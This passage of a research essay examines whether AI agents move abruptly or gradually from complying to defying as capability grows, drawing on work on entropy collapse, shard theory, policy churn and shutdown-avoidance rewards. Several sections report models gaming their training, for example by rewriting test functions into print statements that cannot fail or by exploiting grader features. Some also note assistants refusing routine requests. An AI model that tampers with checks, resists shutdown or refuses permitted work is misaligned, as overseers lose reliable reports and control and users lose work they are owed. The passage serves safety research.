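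Clipping upsets this balance because PPO and GRPO stop reinforcing a token once its probability moves outside a set range, usually 0.8 to 1.2 times its old value. A token with a probability of 1% reaches the upper limit at 1.2%, while a token at 90% would reach it only at 108%, which is impossible. The upper limit therefore restricts only the less likely tokens. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that clipping biases entropy even when rewards are random. In its experiments with real rewards on mathematics, removing the upper limit raised entropy and removing the lower limit reduced it.

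Rounding can also reduce randomness. According to Petrenko and colleagues, common training software rounds log-probabilities to a 16-bit format before comparing old and new values. This makes the computed ratio slightly too large on average, so tokens hit the upper limit too early and the lower limit too late. Some of the lost randomness therefore comes from the software rather than the task.

But clipping and rounding can't fully explain the loss of entropy. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, compared ordinary GRPO, which makes eight updates on each batch of responses, with a version that makes only one. With a single update, the old and new probabilities are equal, so clipping has no effect. Entropy fell from about 0.25 to almost zero in both versions, mostly in the first 50 steps. Petrenko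 and colleagues found that algorithms of this kind usually keep more entropy than PPO-style ones, but they agree that entropy still falls when a model's most likely answers are already good.

### How general is the fall?

Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained a model on mathematics and found that its entropy, a measure of randomness, also fell on prompts from outside mathematics, though by less. Entropy fell further when the training data was less varied. Agents that use tools can lose entropy too. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, recalls a search agent whose entropy collapsed at step 30.

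These studies are not fully independent. Jin et al. and Xu et al. both trained the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same set of about 17,000 mathematics problems, and other groups used closely related models. Companies that train the largest models may use different algorithms and far more varied tasks.

Entropy is less closely linked to accuracy than to training. Jin and colleagues correlated entropy with average accuracy over the course of training and found coefficients from −0.89 on a coding benchmark to +0.63 on an instruction-following benchmark. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared training methods and found no consistent relationship between entropy and accuracy. One method drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet its 7-billion-parameter model still solved 71% of the problems on a standard mathematics test. Cui and colleagues cautioned that their formula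 might not be universal, since other groups had seen different patterns. The formula seems to describe what happens when nothing keeps entropy from falling, and it doesn't establish that every gain in accuracy requires a loss of randomness.

### Certain but wrong

A model can lose its randomness without learning which action is best. Before GRPO training, the model that Jin and colleagues studied generally gave correct answers higher probabilities than wrong ones. Training raised both probabilities but narrowed the gap between them, so the model's confidence became a poorer guide to whether it was right. Adding a small entropy penalty worsened this overconfidence, while a small entropy bonus reduced it. These results are consistent with a causal link between entropy collapse and overconfidence, but they come from a few runs on a single model.

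Overconfidence matters for the smoothing claim because softmax links the log-odds of the agent's choice to the value gap between its options. A well-calibrated agent that found complying and defying about equally good would choose each about half the time, and tests near c = 0.5 would show this mix. An overconfident agent might choose one of them 99.9% of the time there. It could then switch abruptly, well before or well after the point where the two options are actually equal in value.

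### Would a higher sampling temperature prevent it?

Developers could make a model sample more randomly during training, but the two-action equation suggests that this only delays the collapse. If the model samples at temperature T and training optimizes the policy at that temperature, then

dp/dt = 2p²(1 − p)²Δ/T².

Doubling the temperature quadruples the training time needed to move from one probability to another. Suppose a model's scores lead it to choose the better action 90% of the time at T = 1. The same scores give 75% at T = 2. With Δ = 1, training from these scores raises the probability to 99.9% after 500 time units at T = 1 and after about 2,000 at T = 2. The gap between the scores keeps growing until it offsets the higher temperature.

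The effect is different when the better action starts out rare. A probability of 0.1% at T = 1 becomes 3% at T = 2, so the model tries the action far more often, and its probability reaches 50% after 77 units instead of 506. A developer who tests at the training temperature also has more early cases to notice.

The finished model's randomness also depends on the temperature at which people run it. If training at T = 2 leaves the worse action with a probability of one in a thousand, running the model at T = 1 doubles the log-odds and reduces that probability to about one in a million. A test at T = 1 would then make the model look much more deterministic than it was during training.

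This calculation does not account for the many thousands of tokens a language model chooses among at each step. A high temperature makes nonsense more likely as well as useful alternatives. To keep entropy up indefinitely, training needs a push toward randomness that persists or strengthens as entropy falls.

### Keeping randomness without losing accuracy

A fixed entropy bonus pushes a policy toward randomness, but developers have to choose its weight carefully. Cui and colleagues found that entropy hardly changed at weights of 0.0001 and 0.001 and exploded at 0.01. At 0.005 it stayed stable, but accuracy was no better than without the bonus. A KL penalty also stabilized entropy but made accuracy worse.

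Jin and colleagues had more success with a bonus that adjusts itself. They measured the model's entropy before training, switched the bonus on whenever entropy fell below that level, and strengthened it for as long as entropy stayed low. Entropy dropped at first, then recovered and hovered around its original value. Accuracy on a competition mathematics test kept rising and ended higher than in a run without the bonus, so in this experiment at least, the model could improve without a lasting loss of randomness.

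Other methods change which tokens drive the learning. Cui and colleagues found that a tiny fraction of tokens had covariances hundreds of times the average, and therefore contributed heavily to the collapse in entropy. Their Clip-Cov method excludes about one token in 5,000 from each update, chosen from those with high covariance, and their KL-Cov method penalizes changes to such tokens. On a 32-billion-parameter model, average accuracy across seven mathematics benchmarks was 45.8% with GRPO, 50.3% with Clip-Cov and 52.2% with KL-Cov. The gains on a 7-billion-parameter model were only about two points. KL-Cov kept entropy more than ten times as high as it was under ordinary GRPO after the collapse.

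Clipping can serve the same purpose. Jin and colleagues raised the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28 times the old probability, and entropy increased instead of collapsing. Petrenko and colleagues adjusted the limits automatically to hold entropy near a target. Luo and colleagues gave more weight to unlikely tokens in successful responses whenever entropy fell below a target, which kept entropy stable for more than 5,000 steps on 7-billion-parameter models. They tested mathematics and multi-step tool use, and reported accuracy 4 to 8 points higher than rival methods on two competition tests. Xu and colleagues rescaled the updates that raise and lower entropy so that their effects cancel. If the total downward effect is three times the upward effect, their formula halves the updates that lower entropy and multiplies those that raise it by 1.5.

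Most of these results come from the methods' inventors, and independent tests have been less favorable. Verma found that raising the upper clipping limit was not enough to stabilize the search agent. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* reports that a 7-billion-parameter model trained with Clip-Cov solved 60.8% of problems on a mathematics test at training step 3,600 but only 0.2% at step 4,000. By then its responses reached the maximum length and almost never contained an answer in the required format. Preserving randomness therefore doesn't guarantee that behavior changes gradually over training.

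Developers might also give up the randomness once the model no longer needs it to explore. Petrenko and colleagues found that models performed better when entropy had stayed high over most of training, while differences in the last few steps hardly mattered. In *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) recommend lowering entropy toward the end of training to make the model's output accurate and stable. One of their schedules lets it fall to a fifth of its starting value. Developers who value randomness as a way to explore during training have little reason to leave much of it in the model they release.

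### Training agents to choose at random

Elliott Thornley and colleagues made random choice the goal in 2025 work on preventing AI agents from resisting shutdown. Their simulated agents moved around small grids collecting coins, and could press a button to postpone the end of a run. An agent given an ordinary reward for coins learns to choose whichever run length lets it collect more.

Thornley and colleagues changed the reward in two ways. They divided the coins an agent collected by the most it could have collected in a run of that length, so longer runs were not worth more in themselves. They also reduced the reward whenever the agent chose a length it had already chosen in the same series of runs. The agent could not remember its earlier choices.

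To see why this favors randomness, suppose an agent makes two runs, each with one of two possible lengths, and earns 1 point for a new length and 0.9 for a repeat. An agent that always chooses the same length earns 1.9 points. An agent that chooses by coin toss repeats a length half the time and earns 1.95 on average, the most that any agent without memory can get. An agent with memory could alternate and earn 2, so the reward favors randomness only because the agent can't tell the first run from the second. The theorem about deterministic optima doesn't apply to agents that can't tell their situations apart.

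Agents trained with a reward that favors random choice chose between short and long runs at close to even odds, and still collected coins effectively. Agents trained with the ordinary reward almost always chose one length. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't have to produce deterministic agents, even over long training, if the reward favors randomness.

This kind of randomness also behaves differently from softmax. The reward does not depend on how many more coins a longer run offers, so raising that number should leave the chance of postponing shutdown near one half, with no abrupt shift to smooth out. Thornley also argues that an agent with no preference between lengths would not give up anything to change its chance of being shut down. The coin experiments do not establish this, and a capable model that kept track of its past choices might not stay random.

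### What token entropy leaves out

Apart from the coin-collecting agents, the evidence in this section is about the entropy of individual tokens, mostly on mathematics and code. None of it measures how often a model would choose a harmful plan if it faced the same choice repeatedly.

A single decision contributes very little to the entropy of a long text. The model in Xu and colleagues' experiment started with an average entropy of about 0.25 per token. At that average, a 1,000-token response has a total entropy of 250, of which an even choice between complying and defying accounts for only 0.69. If that choice became completely deterministic, the average would fall by less than 0.3%. Conversely, if the average fell to 0.001, the total would still be 1, enough for the model to comply or defy with equal probability and write almost everything else deterministically.

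*Group Entropy-Controlled Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that the same policy can have quite different entropy on different kinds of task. A model that solves an equation nearly the same way every time may still vary in whether it exploits a security hole. Reinforcement learning on equations might not affect that variation, while rewards for finishing a task by any means could remove it quickly.

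A more direct test would be to give a model the same tempting opportunities before and after reinforcement learning, repeating each prompt many times, and count how often it planned to take them. If its choices varied across repetitions of the same prompt before training but were always the same afterward, training would have removed the randomness from its decisions, even if the overall rate had not changed.

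## Learned heuristics in place of maximization

A policy can be deterministic without maximizing anything. A driver who takes the ring road whenever it rains is predictable but never compares routes. If a trained network consists of rules like this, its behavior can stay the same when the best action changes, until further training or reasoning reveals the better option.

### The case that networks don't maximize over plans

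The alignment researcher Alex Turner argued for this view in several essays in 2022, one of them written with Garrett Baker. His first argument resembles the complaint in the LessWrong exchange that argmax favors overestimated plans. An AI that searched all possible plans for the one it predicts will produce the most diamonds would probably pick a plan that produces objects it mistakes for diamonds. Turner concludes that a sensible agent would avoid such a search, and that argmax over plans is therefore a bad model even of very intelligent systems.

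He illustrates this with a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. In one version the boy cares only about how she would rate his plans, and in the other he cares about working hard. Both do their homework at first. As the first boy gets smarter, he notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and that plans that keep him near the teacher get better ratings. Eventually he might find a meaningless scribble that would make her rate a plan at ten million. The second boy has no reason to look for ways to raise her ratings.

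Turner and others developed an alternative account called shard theory. A shard is a group of learned influences that affect decisions in particular contexts. Someone who likes candy might have thousands of small rules, such as reaching for candy when it is in view, or planning to get some when hungry. Past rewards built up these rules one at a time. The person would still like candy if a single rule were deleted, and nothing in their head computes a total candy-value to maximize. When several shards are active, each pushes for or against the plan under consideration.

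An agent like this can still plan. In Turner's sketch of a diamond-making agent, the planner generates five changes to the current plan, adopts the first one it expects to yield more diamonds, and stops when it can't find an improvement. Suppose a comply/defy agent plans this way, its current plan is to comply, and each change it generates has a 1% chance of being "defy". If the agent judges values correctly, it never defies when c is below 0.5. Just above 0.5, it defies in 5% of decisions if it generates five changes, 63% if it generates 100 and 99.3% if it generates 500. The agent switches to the new optimum only when its search finds it, so the longer it searches, the closer its behavior comes to the maximizer's abrupt shift.

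### A hundred rules

Suppose a policy consists of a hundred rules. Each rule recommends complying when c is below its threshold and defying when c is above it. The thresholds are spread evenly from c = 0.2 to c = 0.8. Each threshold might reflect how capable the agent was when training first rewarded defiance in a particular kind of task.

If each rule governs its own kind of situation, and all kinds are equally common, the share of defiant behavior rises in a straight line from 0% at c = 0.2 to 100% at c = 0.8. It passes 10% at c = 0.26 and 90% at c = 0.74, so the switch width is 0.48. This is slightly more than for a softmax policy with τ = 10, even though the agent has no randomness. A developer who tested every kind of situation would have a warning interval of 0.3, the range of capability between the first expected case of defiance and the point where the agent defies half the time.

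If all hundred rules instead vote in every situation, the majority flips at c = 0.5, so the agent never defies below that point and always defies above it, just as a maximizer would. The thresholds differ as much as before, but the majority vote hides the differences. Heuristics therefore smooth behavior only when different heuristics govern different situations.

Real networks probably do some of both. The next table assumes a very large collection of rules with the same spread of thresholds. Each situation triggers a random sample of them, and the majority of that sample decides.

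| Rules that vote in each situation | Switch width |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.37 |
| 9 | 0.24 |
| 25 | 0.15 |
| All | 0 |

A network may also add up its rules' effects on the log-odds of defying and sample its action from the result, instead of following the majority. If each of the hundred rules adds or subtracts 0.1, the switch width is 0.13, and if each adds or subtracts 1, the width is 0.013. At 0.02 per rule, the agent defies 12% of the time when every rule counts against defiance and 88% when every rule counts toward it, so the switch is never complete.

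Training may also reduce the spread of the thresholds. At c = 0.3, the agent whose rules divide the situations defies in 17% of them, although defying loses 20 points on average. Reinforcement learning at that capability level would make those rules less likely to produce defiance. If enough training narrowed the thresholds to between 0.45 and 0.55, the switch width would fall to 0.08, even with a separate rule for every kind of situation.

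### Do many values become one?

Turner proposed giving an AI a diamond shard by rewarding it for collecting diamonds. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment research group, objected that training only on diamonds would produce an unintelligent robot. He argued that to make an AI capable enough to matter, developers would have to reward it in tasks that require thinking, which would reinforce other internal goals, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. He added that even the diamond goal might split into goals such as a liking for glittering things or for being near diamonds.

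Soares expects trouble once such an AI reflects on its goals, because the result depends heavily on how it resolves conflicts between them. Most people could not kill a hundred thousand people one after another, yet people can drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who noticed this inconsistency could decide to care more about distant strangers or less about the people in front of them. Soares thinks the AI would end up pursuing whatever best satisfies its jumble of goals, in which case a collection of heuristics would have come to act like a maximizer. He thinks this probably means filling the universe with something other than diamonds.

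Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, thinks that shard theory neglects its most interesting question, which is how rational agents emerge from collections of shards. He describes a spectrum from heuristic to agent, along which simple rules combine into larger units that pursue goals more and more consistently. He uses the term "value systematization" for the process by which narrow values become special cases of a broader one. For example, a person who cares about others' welfare may become a utilitarian who judges every act by its effect on total welfare. Another critic complained that shard theory starts with rules like "if a diamond is nearby, go to it" and ends with shards that negotiate like rational agents, with little explanation of what happens in between.

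In the hundred-rules example, systematization would replace rules that each cover different situations with rules that jointly decide each one. An agent that noticed it complied in one kind of task and defied in another, with the same chance of success in both, might settle on a single policy. Its rate of defiance would then rise from 67% to 100% at c = 0.6 and fall from 33% to zero at c = 0.4. A developer might take the fall for an improvement in safety, although the agent would now switch abruptly from compliance to defiance at c = 0.5. The agent might also adopt the new policy during one long train of thought, with no change in payoffs or abilities.

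Turner concedes that the theory has a substantial gap between simple rules and reflective agents. He describes shards as interlocking heuristics from which intelligence is gradually built, and denies that they are just shallow statistical tricks. He also cites his later study of a maze-solving network as evidence that real systems develop several values that depend on the situation. To the question of how agents reflect, he answers that an agent's present values determine what it thinks about. An agent that cares about diamonds can predict that some lines of thought would mislead it and leave it with fewer diamonds, so it avoids them. Soares finds this inadequate because it doesn't explain why the diamond shard would prevail over the others.

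Turner's argument gives stronger support to the claim that agents don't search exhaustively for flaws in a goal than to the claim that their behavior changes gradually. An agent with stable, sensible values can change its plans abruptly whenever it finds a plan that serves those values better. The boy who cares about working hard, for example, might drop his old way of studying the same afternoon he learns of a better one. Turner could therefore be right about how trained networks work even if the smoothing claim is false.

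### Heuristics that add up to exact answers

Researchers can look for heuristics directly by examining a network's internal activity. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, answer problems such as "226 − 68 =". They replaced the activity of one part of the network at a time with its activity on a different problem, and measured how much the answer changed. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the middle and later layers were enough to produce most of the correct answers.

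An automatic procedure matched 91% of the most important neurons to simple patterns. One neuron responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to particular digits or to the remainder after division. Each neuron whose pattern is present adds a little to the score of 158, and together they give it the highest score. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and found that it was already the model's main method early in training.

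Each neuron responds only to its own pattern, and about 45% of the important neurons for one operation, such as subtraction, are important for that operation alone. But several rules are active on any given problem, and their combined output can be very precise. For example, a rule for 150 to 180 and a rule for numbers that end in 8 leave 158, 168 and 178, and a third rule for 155 to 165 leaves only 158. A network with enough such rules could compute 100c − 50 and switch from complying to defying at exactly c = 0.5, even if no part of it compared the values of the two actions.

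The later paper *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) questions how loose this collection is, proposing that the heuristic neurons may be fragments of circuits that each handle one digit position. For example, a neuron that responds to results with a remainder of 4 after division by 5 may be tracking the last digit. The analysis is small and exploratory, but it is a useful warning that part of an orderly procedure can look like an isolated rule when examined by itself.

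*Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) supports the looser picture in a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) that computes a formula from several inputs. The study ruled out one natural staged method, in which the network would combine some of the inputs into an intermediate result and pass that on. Information about the inputs mostly traveled along separate routes and came together only at the output. With only 28% of the possible routes kept, the network still gave exactly the right answer on 93% of new problems.

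In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three small Llama models the same calculations as symbols, Python code and word problems to test whether the models used different neurons for each format. The models used a small core of neurons for all three. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, copying the activity of these shared neurons from the successful attempt into the failed one corrected more than 97% of such errors in addition and subtraction.

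In these models, mostly the same neurons determine the answer when the wording changes, which is closer to rules whose outputs are combined than to rules that each handle different situations. The failures also imply that wording affects how strongly the shared rules respond, so an agent with a single set of rules could still switch at different values of c in different phrasings. However, arithmetic has one right answer, and training to predict the next word in large amounts of text rewards getting it exactly right. A network's choices between complying and defying may depend on much less refined rules.

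### Habits that surface features trigger

The way assistants respond to users gives clearer evidence of rules that divide situations. Developers turn a text predictor into an assistant by training it further on many datasets, each meant to teach one behavior. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) argues that models also pick up accidental links between a behavior and the wording or format of its dataset. Asked "Is 5+8=13?", Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 answered that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. The larger Sonnet 4.5 refused to write a routine programming function, apparently because the request mentioned vouchers and invoices.

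Murray and colleagues built an automated search that combines features of prompts and keeps those that produce inappropriate behavior. Of the 75 outputs it selected for each model and behavior, 52% for Haiku 4.5 and 9% for Opus 4.5 contradicted the user without good reason. For needless refusals, the figures were 100% and 1%. These percentages don't measure how often users would run into the failures, because the search was looking for them. But the failures didn't depend on exact wording. When the researchers rephrased each of the worst prompts 20 times and sampled 100 responses to every version, the average failure rate was still in the tens of percent for most of the behaviors they tested.

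Researchers traced several of the open model Tülu 3's habits of responding to irrelevant cues to particular patterns in its training data. The habits remained after the model's final stage of reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can therefore make a model's outputs less random without removing such habits.

Habits like these could make a shift gradual, because a model with many separate triggers might adopt a new behavior in one kind of situation at a time. They could also keep behavior from following the optimum at all, since a refusal triggered by the word "invoice" doesn't depend on c. A developer who varied only the payoffs would conclude that this model was stable.

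### Policy churn

Heuristics also change during training, and in some agents they change very fast. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) studied agents that learn Atari games by estimating the value of each action and usually taking the one with the highest estimate. A single update changed the preferred action in about 9% of situations for one standard agent and about 6% for another.

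Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 specialists, including three inventors of the original algorithm, how many updates it would take for the agent's preferred action to change in 10% of situations. The median guess was 1,000, but the measured value was about one. Over a full run of ten million updates, the preferred action changed about a million times in the average situation. At the end of training, when scores had stopped improving, each update still changed the preferred action in about 5% of situations.

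A deep network uses the same parameters in every situation, so an update based on a few dozen moments of play slightly alters its value estimates everywhere. When the gap in value between two actions is small, a slight error is enough to reverse their ranking. Churn fell substantially with an algorithm that widens these gaps, and dramatically when only a simple linear part of the network kept learning. Yet most of the changes were between actions with different effects.

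Churn makes behavior gradual only on average across versions of an agent, as with a group of agents that each have a different fixed error. Suppose a comply/defy agent's estimate of the value gap drifts during training, with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 5 points. At c = 0.45, where defying is worth 5 points less than complying, about 16% of saved versions would defy. At c = 0.3, about one in 30,000 would. If a developer tested one version a thousand times and then released another after a little more training, the developer might not learn from the tests what the released version would do near the tie.

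Schaul and colleagues suggested that agents with stochastic policies might churn less, because their action probabilities can shift slightly without one action replacing another, but their preliminary experiment hinted otherwise. In *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, Tang and Berseth (2024) later found churn in PPO and SAC, which both learn stochastic policies. PPO's clipping limits policy changes only in the states an update trains on, so the same update can change the policy more in other states. Churn in PPO also grew with network size.

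Tang and Berseth reduced churn by adding a penalty for changing the network's outputs on a separate batch of situations. The penalty usually also improved performance. With networks four times the usual width, it raised a simulated walking robot's average score from about 3,000 to about 4,900. Developers who want successive versions of a model to behave alike can therefore reduce churn.

It is uncertain whether large language models churn as much. *Scalable Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Batch Scaling* (2026) notes that their reinforcement learning uses much smaller batches than their earlier training, and Schaul and colleagues suspect that noise from small batches is one cause of churn. But the Atari agents had only a few million parameters and learned to play from scratch, whereas a language model starts reinforcement learning with well-established behavior.

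### What written reasoning changes

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act. A model whose habits would produce a gradual switch could write "the chance of success is 0.51, so defying is worth 51 points and complying is worth 50", and then defy. At c = 0.49, the same reasoning would lead it to comply. The switch becomes abrupt again, even though training never gave the network an internal procedure for comparing plans, because the model compares them in its written reasoning.

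The switch is sharper when the model knows c more accurately. If the model estimates c separately each time with a normally distributed error of 0.05, the switch width is 0.13. Sampling several lines of reasoning and following the majority would narrow the switch further. For example, if a single line of reasoning leads to defying 60% of the time, the majority of 25 independent ones leads to it 85% of the time. If a document misstated c, taking the majority would not remove the error, because every line of reasoning would repeat it.

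An agent may also reason about only some of its decisions. Suppose the agent with a hundred separate rules calculates expected values in half of all situations and follows its rules in the rest. Its rate of defiance climbs slowly to 25% just below c = 0.5, jumps to 75%, then climbs slowly again. The early cases of defiance come entirely from the rules, and a developer who extrapolated from them would not predict the jump. Longer reasoning can increase this effect by producing options that the rules don't cover, just as generating 500 changes to a plan instead of five made the planning agent defy far more often.

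A model that can do the calculation will not necessarily act on it. Haiku 4.5 correctly gave 5 + 8 as 13 but still contradicted the user, although it answered before writing the sum. The experiments on pain levels and the Prisoner's Dilemma were designed to vary payoffs, not the amount of reasoning, so they can't separate habit from calculation. An experimenter could separate them by raising c in steps of 0.01 and offering the same choice with and without room to reason. If reasoning made the switch sharper, the experimenter could then change 51 points to 49 in the written calculation and see whether the model still defied. If it did, the calculation did not determine its choice.

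## Experiments that follow behavior as capability grows

The comply/defy calculations raise c directly, which developers cannot do. They make agents more capable by training larger networks, training them for longer or giving them finer control, and they usually learn afterward how this changed the agents' behavior. Several research groups have made such changes step by step and recorded what the trained agents did.

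### Larger networks and flawed rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents in four simulated environments on nine flawed proxy rewards. They also computed a true reward that the agents never received. They varied the network's parameter count by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment.

Larger networks often earned more proxy reward. The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it fell sharply at a particular network size.

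| Environment | Training algorithm | Flawed rewards | True reward fell | Fell sharply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | PPO | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Covid restrictions | PPO | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Insulin dosing | SAC | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Atari game Riverraid | IMPALA | 2 | 0 | 0 |

In one traffic case, the agent controls cars that need to merge from a ramp onto a highway. The true reward favors short commutes, while the proxy favors a high average speed. Agents with small networks merged, which briefly slowed the other traffic. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. Average speed rose, because the cars on the highway far outnumbered the stopped ones, but the average commute became much longer.

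This jump has a different cause from the switch at c = 0.5. The proxy reward for merging or stopping doesn't depend on the size of the network, so stopping was presumably the better choice for the small networks too, but training found a different policy for the larger ones. Stopping a car doesn't seem hard for a small network to represent, so the threshold may reflect the search for a policy more than what each network could express.

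In the Covid case, the agent decides each day whether to raise, lower or keep the level of restrictions, and its proxy reward leaves out political backlash. Agents with larger networks raised restrictions earlier, before hospitals had begun to fill. This kept both hospital use and average restrictions low, but a real government would have had trouble defending such early restrictions to the public.

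Pan and colleagues also varied three other abilities and describe declines in the true reward without a sharp threshold. In the traffic simulation, they rounded each acceleration to the nearest multiple of a fixed step. As smaller steps made control more precise, the proxy reward stayed roughly constant while the true reward fell. Giving the Covid agent more test results lowered the true reward slightly. In Riverraid, longer training raised both rewards at first, then lowered the true one. Whether a shift looked abrupt therefore depended on which ability they varied.

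### Why randomness didn't prevent the jumps

All four sharp drops came from agents trained with PPO, which learns a stochastic policy. A stochastic policy is therefore not enough to make behavior change gradually from one model to the next. It's harder to say how random these policies were. Pan and colleagues took most of their settings from existing code and don't report the entropy settings, the number of random seeds or the exact spacing of network sizes. Some agents may have been close to deterministic by the end of training.

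The type of randomness also matters. The traffic agents choose an acceleration from a continuous range. PPO usually handles such actions by adding normally distributed noise to one preferred value, which doesn't stop the best value from jumping, as in the earlier example of two targets on a line. The Covid agent chooses among three separate actions, so its randomness is closer to softmax, but it repeats the choice every day for 200 days. An agent that raises restrictions with a probability of 2% a day has a 25% chance of doing so at least once in two weeks. At 10% a day, the chance is 77%.

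The sharp drops could also be partly an effect of how far apart the policies were in size. For a later test, the researchers labeled between 10 and 23 policies for each of five flawed rewards as clearly acceptable or clearly problematic. If ten policies were spread evenly over a thousandfold range of sizes, each would have about twice as many parameters as the one before. A behavior that went from rare to usual within one doubling would look like a jump.

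The later test measured whether a detector could spot the problematic policies by comparing their action probabilities with those of a small, trusted network. The best detector for each reward ranked a random problematic policy above a random acceptable one between 71% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But every detector scored below 60% on at least one reward, so a developer who didn't know which flaw to expect would not have known which detector to use.

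Randomness can even make failures like these possible in more cases. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy unhackable if switching to a policy with a higher proxy reward never lowers the true reward. It proves that when every stochastic policy is allowed, a proxy is unhackable only if either the proxy reward or the true reward is constant.

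One example is a cleaning robot. Suppose the true reward is 1 for cleaning the attic, 1.5 for the bedroom and 2 for the kitchen, while the proxy reward is 1 for each room. If the robot always cleans a fixed set of rooms, more proxy reward always means more true reward. This no longer holds if the robot cleans only on some days. A robot that cleans only the attic, on 70% of days, averages 0.7 on both measures, while one that cleans only the kitchen, on 60% of days, averages 0.6 on the proxy and 1.2 on the true reward. The first robot therefore scores higher on the proxy but lower on the true reward. The theorem proves only that such a pair of policies exists. It doesn't show whether training would ever move from one to the other, or how suddenly.

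### Hacking that fails, recedes and returns

Work on language models mostly follows a single model through training. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on programming problems. A program that compiled earned 0.5 points, and one that passed every test earned 3 more. The models could also rewrite the function that ran the tests, though no prompt told them to.

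From the first step, many responses tried to rewrite the tests. Most of these attempts failed because the models wrote new tests that their own programs couldn't pass. By about step 10 the models had largely turned to honest solutions, but they solved few problems. After about step 25 they went back to rewriting the tests, this time replacing the checks with print statements that could not fail. The pattern appeared with all five random seeds for both models.

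This is close to the comply/defy example. An honest solution and a successful rewrite both earn 3.5 points, so the better choice is the one more likely to succeed. The first kind of rewrite was unlikely to succeed, and the models stopped using it. The second kind almost always worked. By the end of training, Phi-4-mini hacked 99.9% of test problems when it had the chance, and Llama-3.2-3B hacked 78.9%.

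Wu and Tang then varied how much reward the models could get from honest solutions. They capped the number of correct solutions that could count toward each update, out of 256 responses, at values from 50 down to 10. With lower caps, the honest phase was shorter and the models returned to hacking earlier. When they instead gave the models easier problems, Phi-4-mini stayed honest, but Llama-3.2-3B, which still solved fewer of them, went back to hacking. The timing of the shift therefore changed gradually with the reward for honesty, even though each run ended mostly in hacking or mostly in honest work.

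Attempts were common, then rare, then common again, which fits poorly with the smoothing claim. A developer who extrapolated from the first 20 steps would have expected the attempts to stop. But the early failures were easy to see, and a developer who took them seriously would have had a warning before any rewrite succeeded reliably.

The KL penalty offered little protection because its weight β was only 0.001. Under the formula for the best policy, a 3-point advantage adds 3,000 to an action's log-odds, while prior odds of one in a million subtract only 13.8.

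### When hacking takes over

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) followed the onset of hacking in 325 training runs on similar programming problems, using Qwen models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. It defines onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled responses hack.

A model's initial hacking rate did not determine when onset came. Some models with higher initial rates took much longer to reach 50%. For the same starting model, onset also depended on the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of responses sampled per problem. Sampling more responses tended to make onset earlier, probably because the model was more likely to produce a rare hack that training could then reinforce. Putting easy problems first also led to early onset.

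In one version, the model could earn full reward by passing only the examples printed in the problem. Early in training, incorrect programs that happened to pass the examples were fairly common. Programs that simply listed the expected outputs were much rarer at first but eventually dominated. A developer who looked only at the most frequent early failures would have focused on the wrong problem.

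Deng and colleagues built a simulator that tracks the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack or anything else for each problem. At each simulated step it samples responses, then adjusts the probabilities for every problem, including those not in the current batch. They fitted it to ten runs of the smaller model and used it to predict the median onset under eight ways of training the larger one. These predictions were off by 11% on average. Estimates from five real runs of the larger model were off by 24%, because onset varied so much from run to run.

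For one of the eight, both errors are zero, probably because none of its runs reached 50% and such runs are counted as reaching it at the last step. Leaving that case out raises the errors to about 13% and 27%. The simulator still does better, and it also helped the researchers choose problem orders that nearly doubled the average time to onset. An abrupt change in training can therefore be fairly predictable, provided the developer has already watched the same change in a smaller model on the same problems, but the simulator would not include a hack that nobody has seen before.

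Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied tasks that a language model grades. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and gave a bonus to responses with an irrelevant feature, such as particular words, praise for the response itself or a certain layout. Hacking appeared in six of eight settings, starting between step 68 and step 478.

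Wang and colleagues dated the onset of hacking to when the gap between the two rewards and the share of high-scoring responses with the feature had both passed set thresholds. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds. In five settings, the onset varied by fewer than 50 steps across the pairs. In the sixth, which rewarded layout, it ranged from step 301 to step 443. They describe hacking as emerging gradually, but in every setting except layout, the rate of hacking rose by at least 40% in the 100 steps after onset. Whether such a rise looks gradual or abrupt can depend on how often one checks the model.

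The layout was also the hardest feature to produce. The untrained model succeeded in 66% of attempts when asked for it directly, compared with at least 95% for the other features. A behavior that the model has to learn may spread more slowly than one it only has to choose more often. Onset also came later when the feature appeared less often in good responses than in bad ones during the first 60 steps, though six settings are too few to support a firm conclusion about this.

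### What earlier training leaves behind

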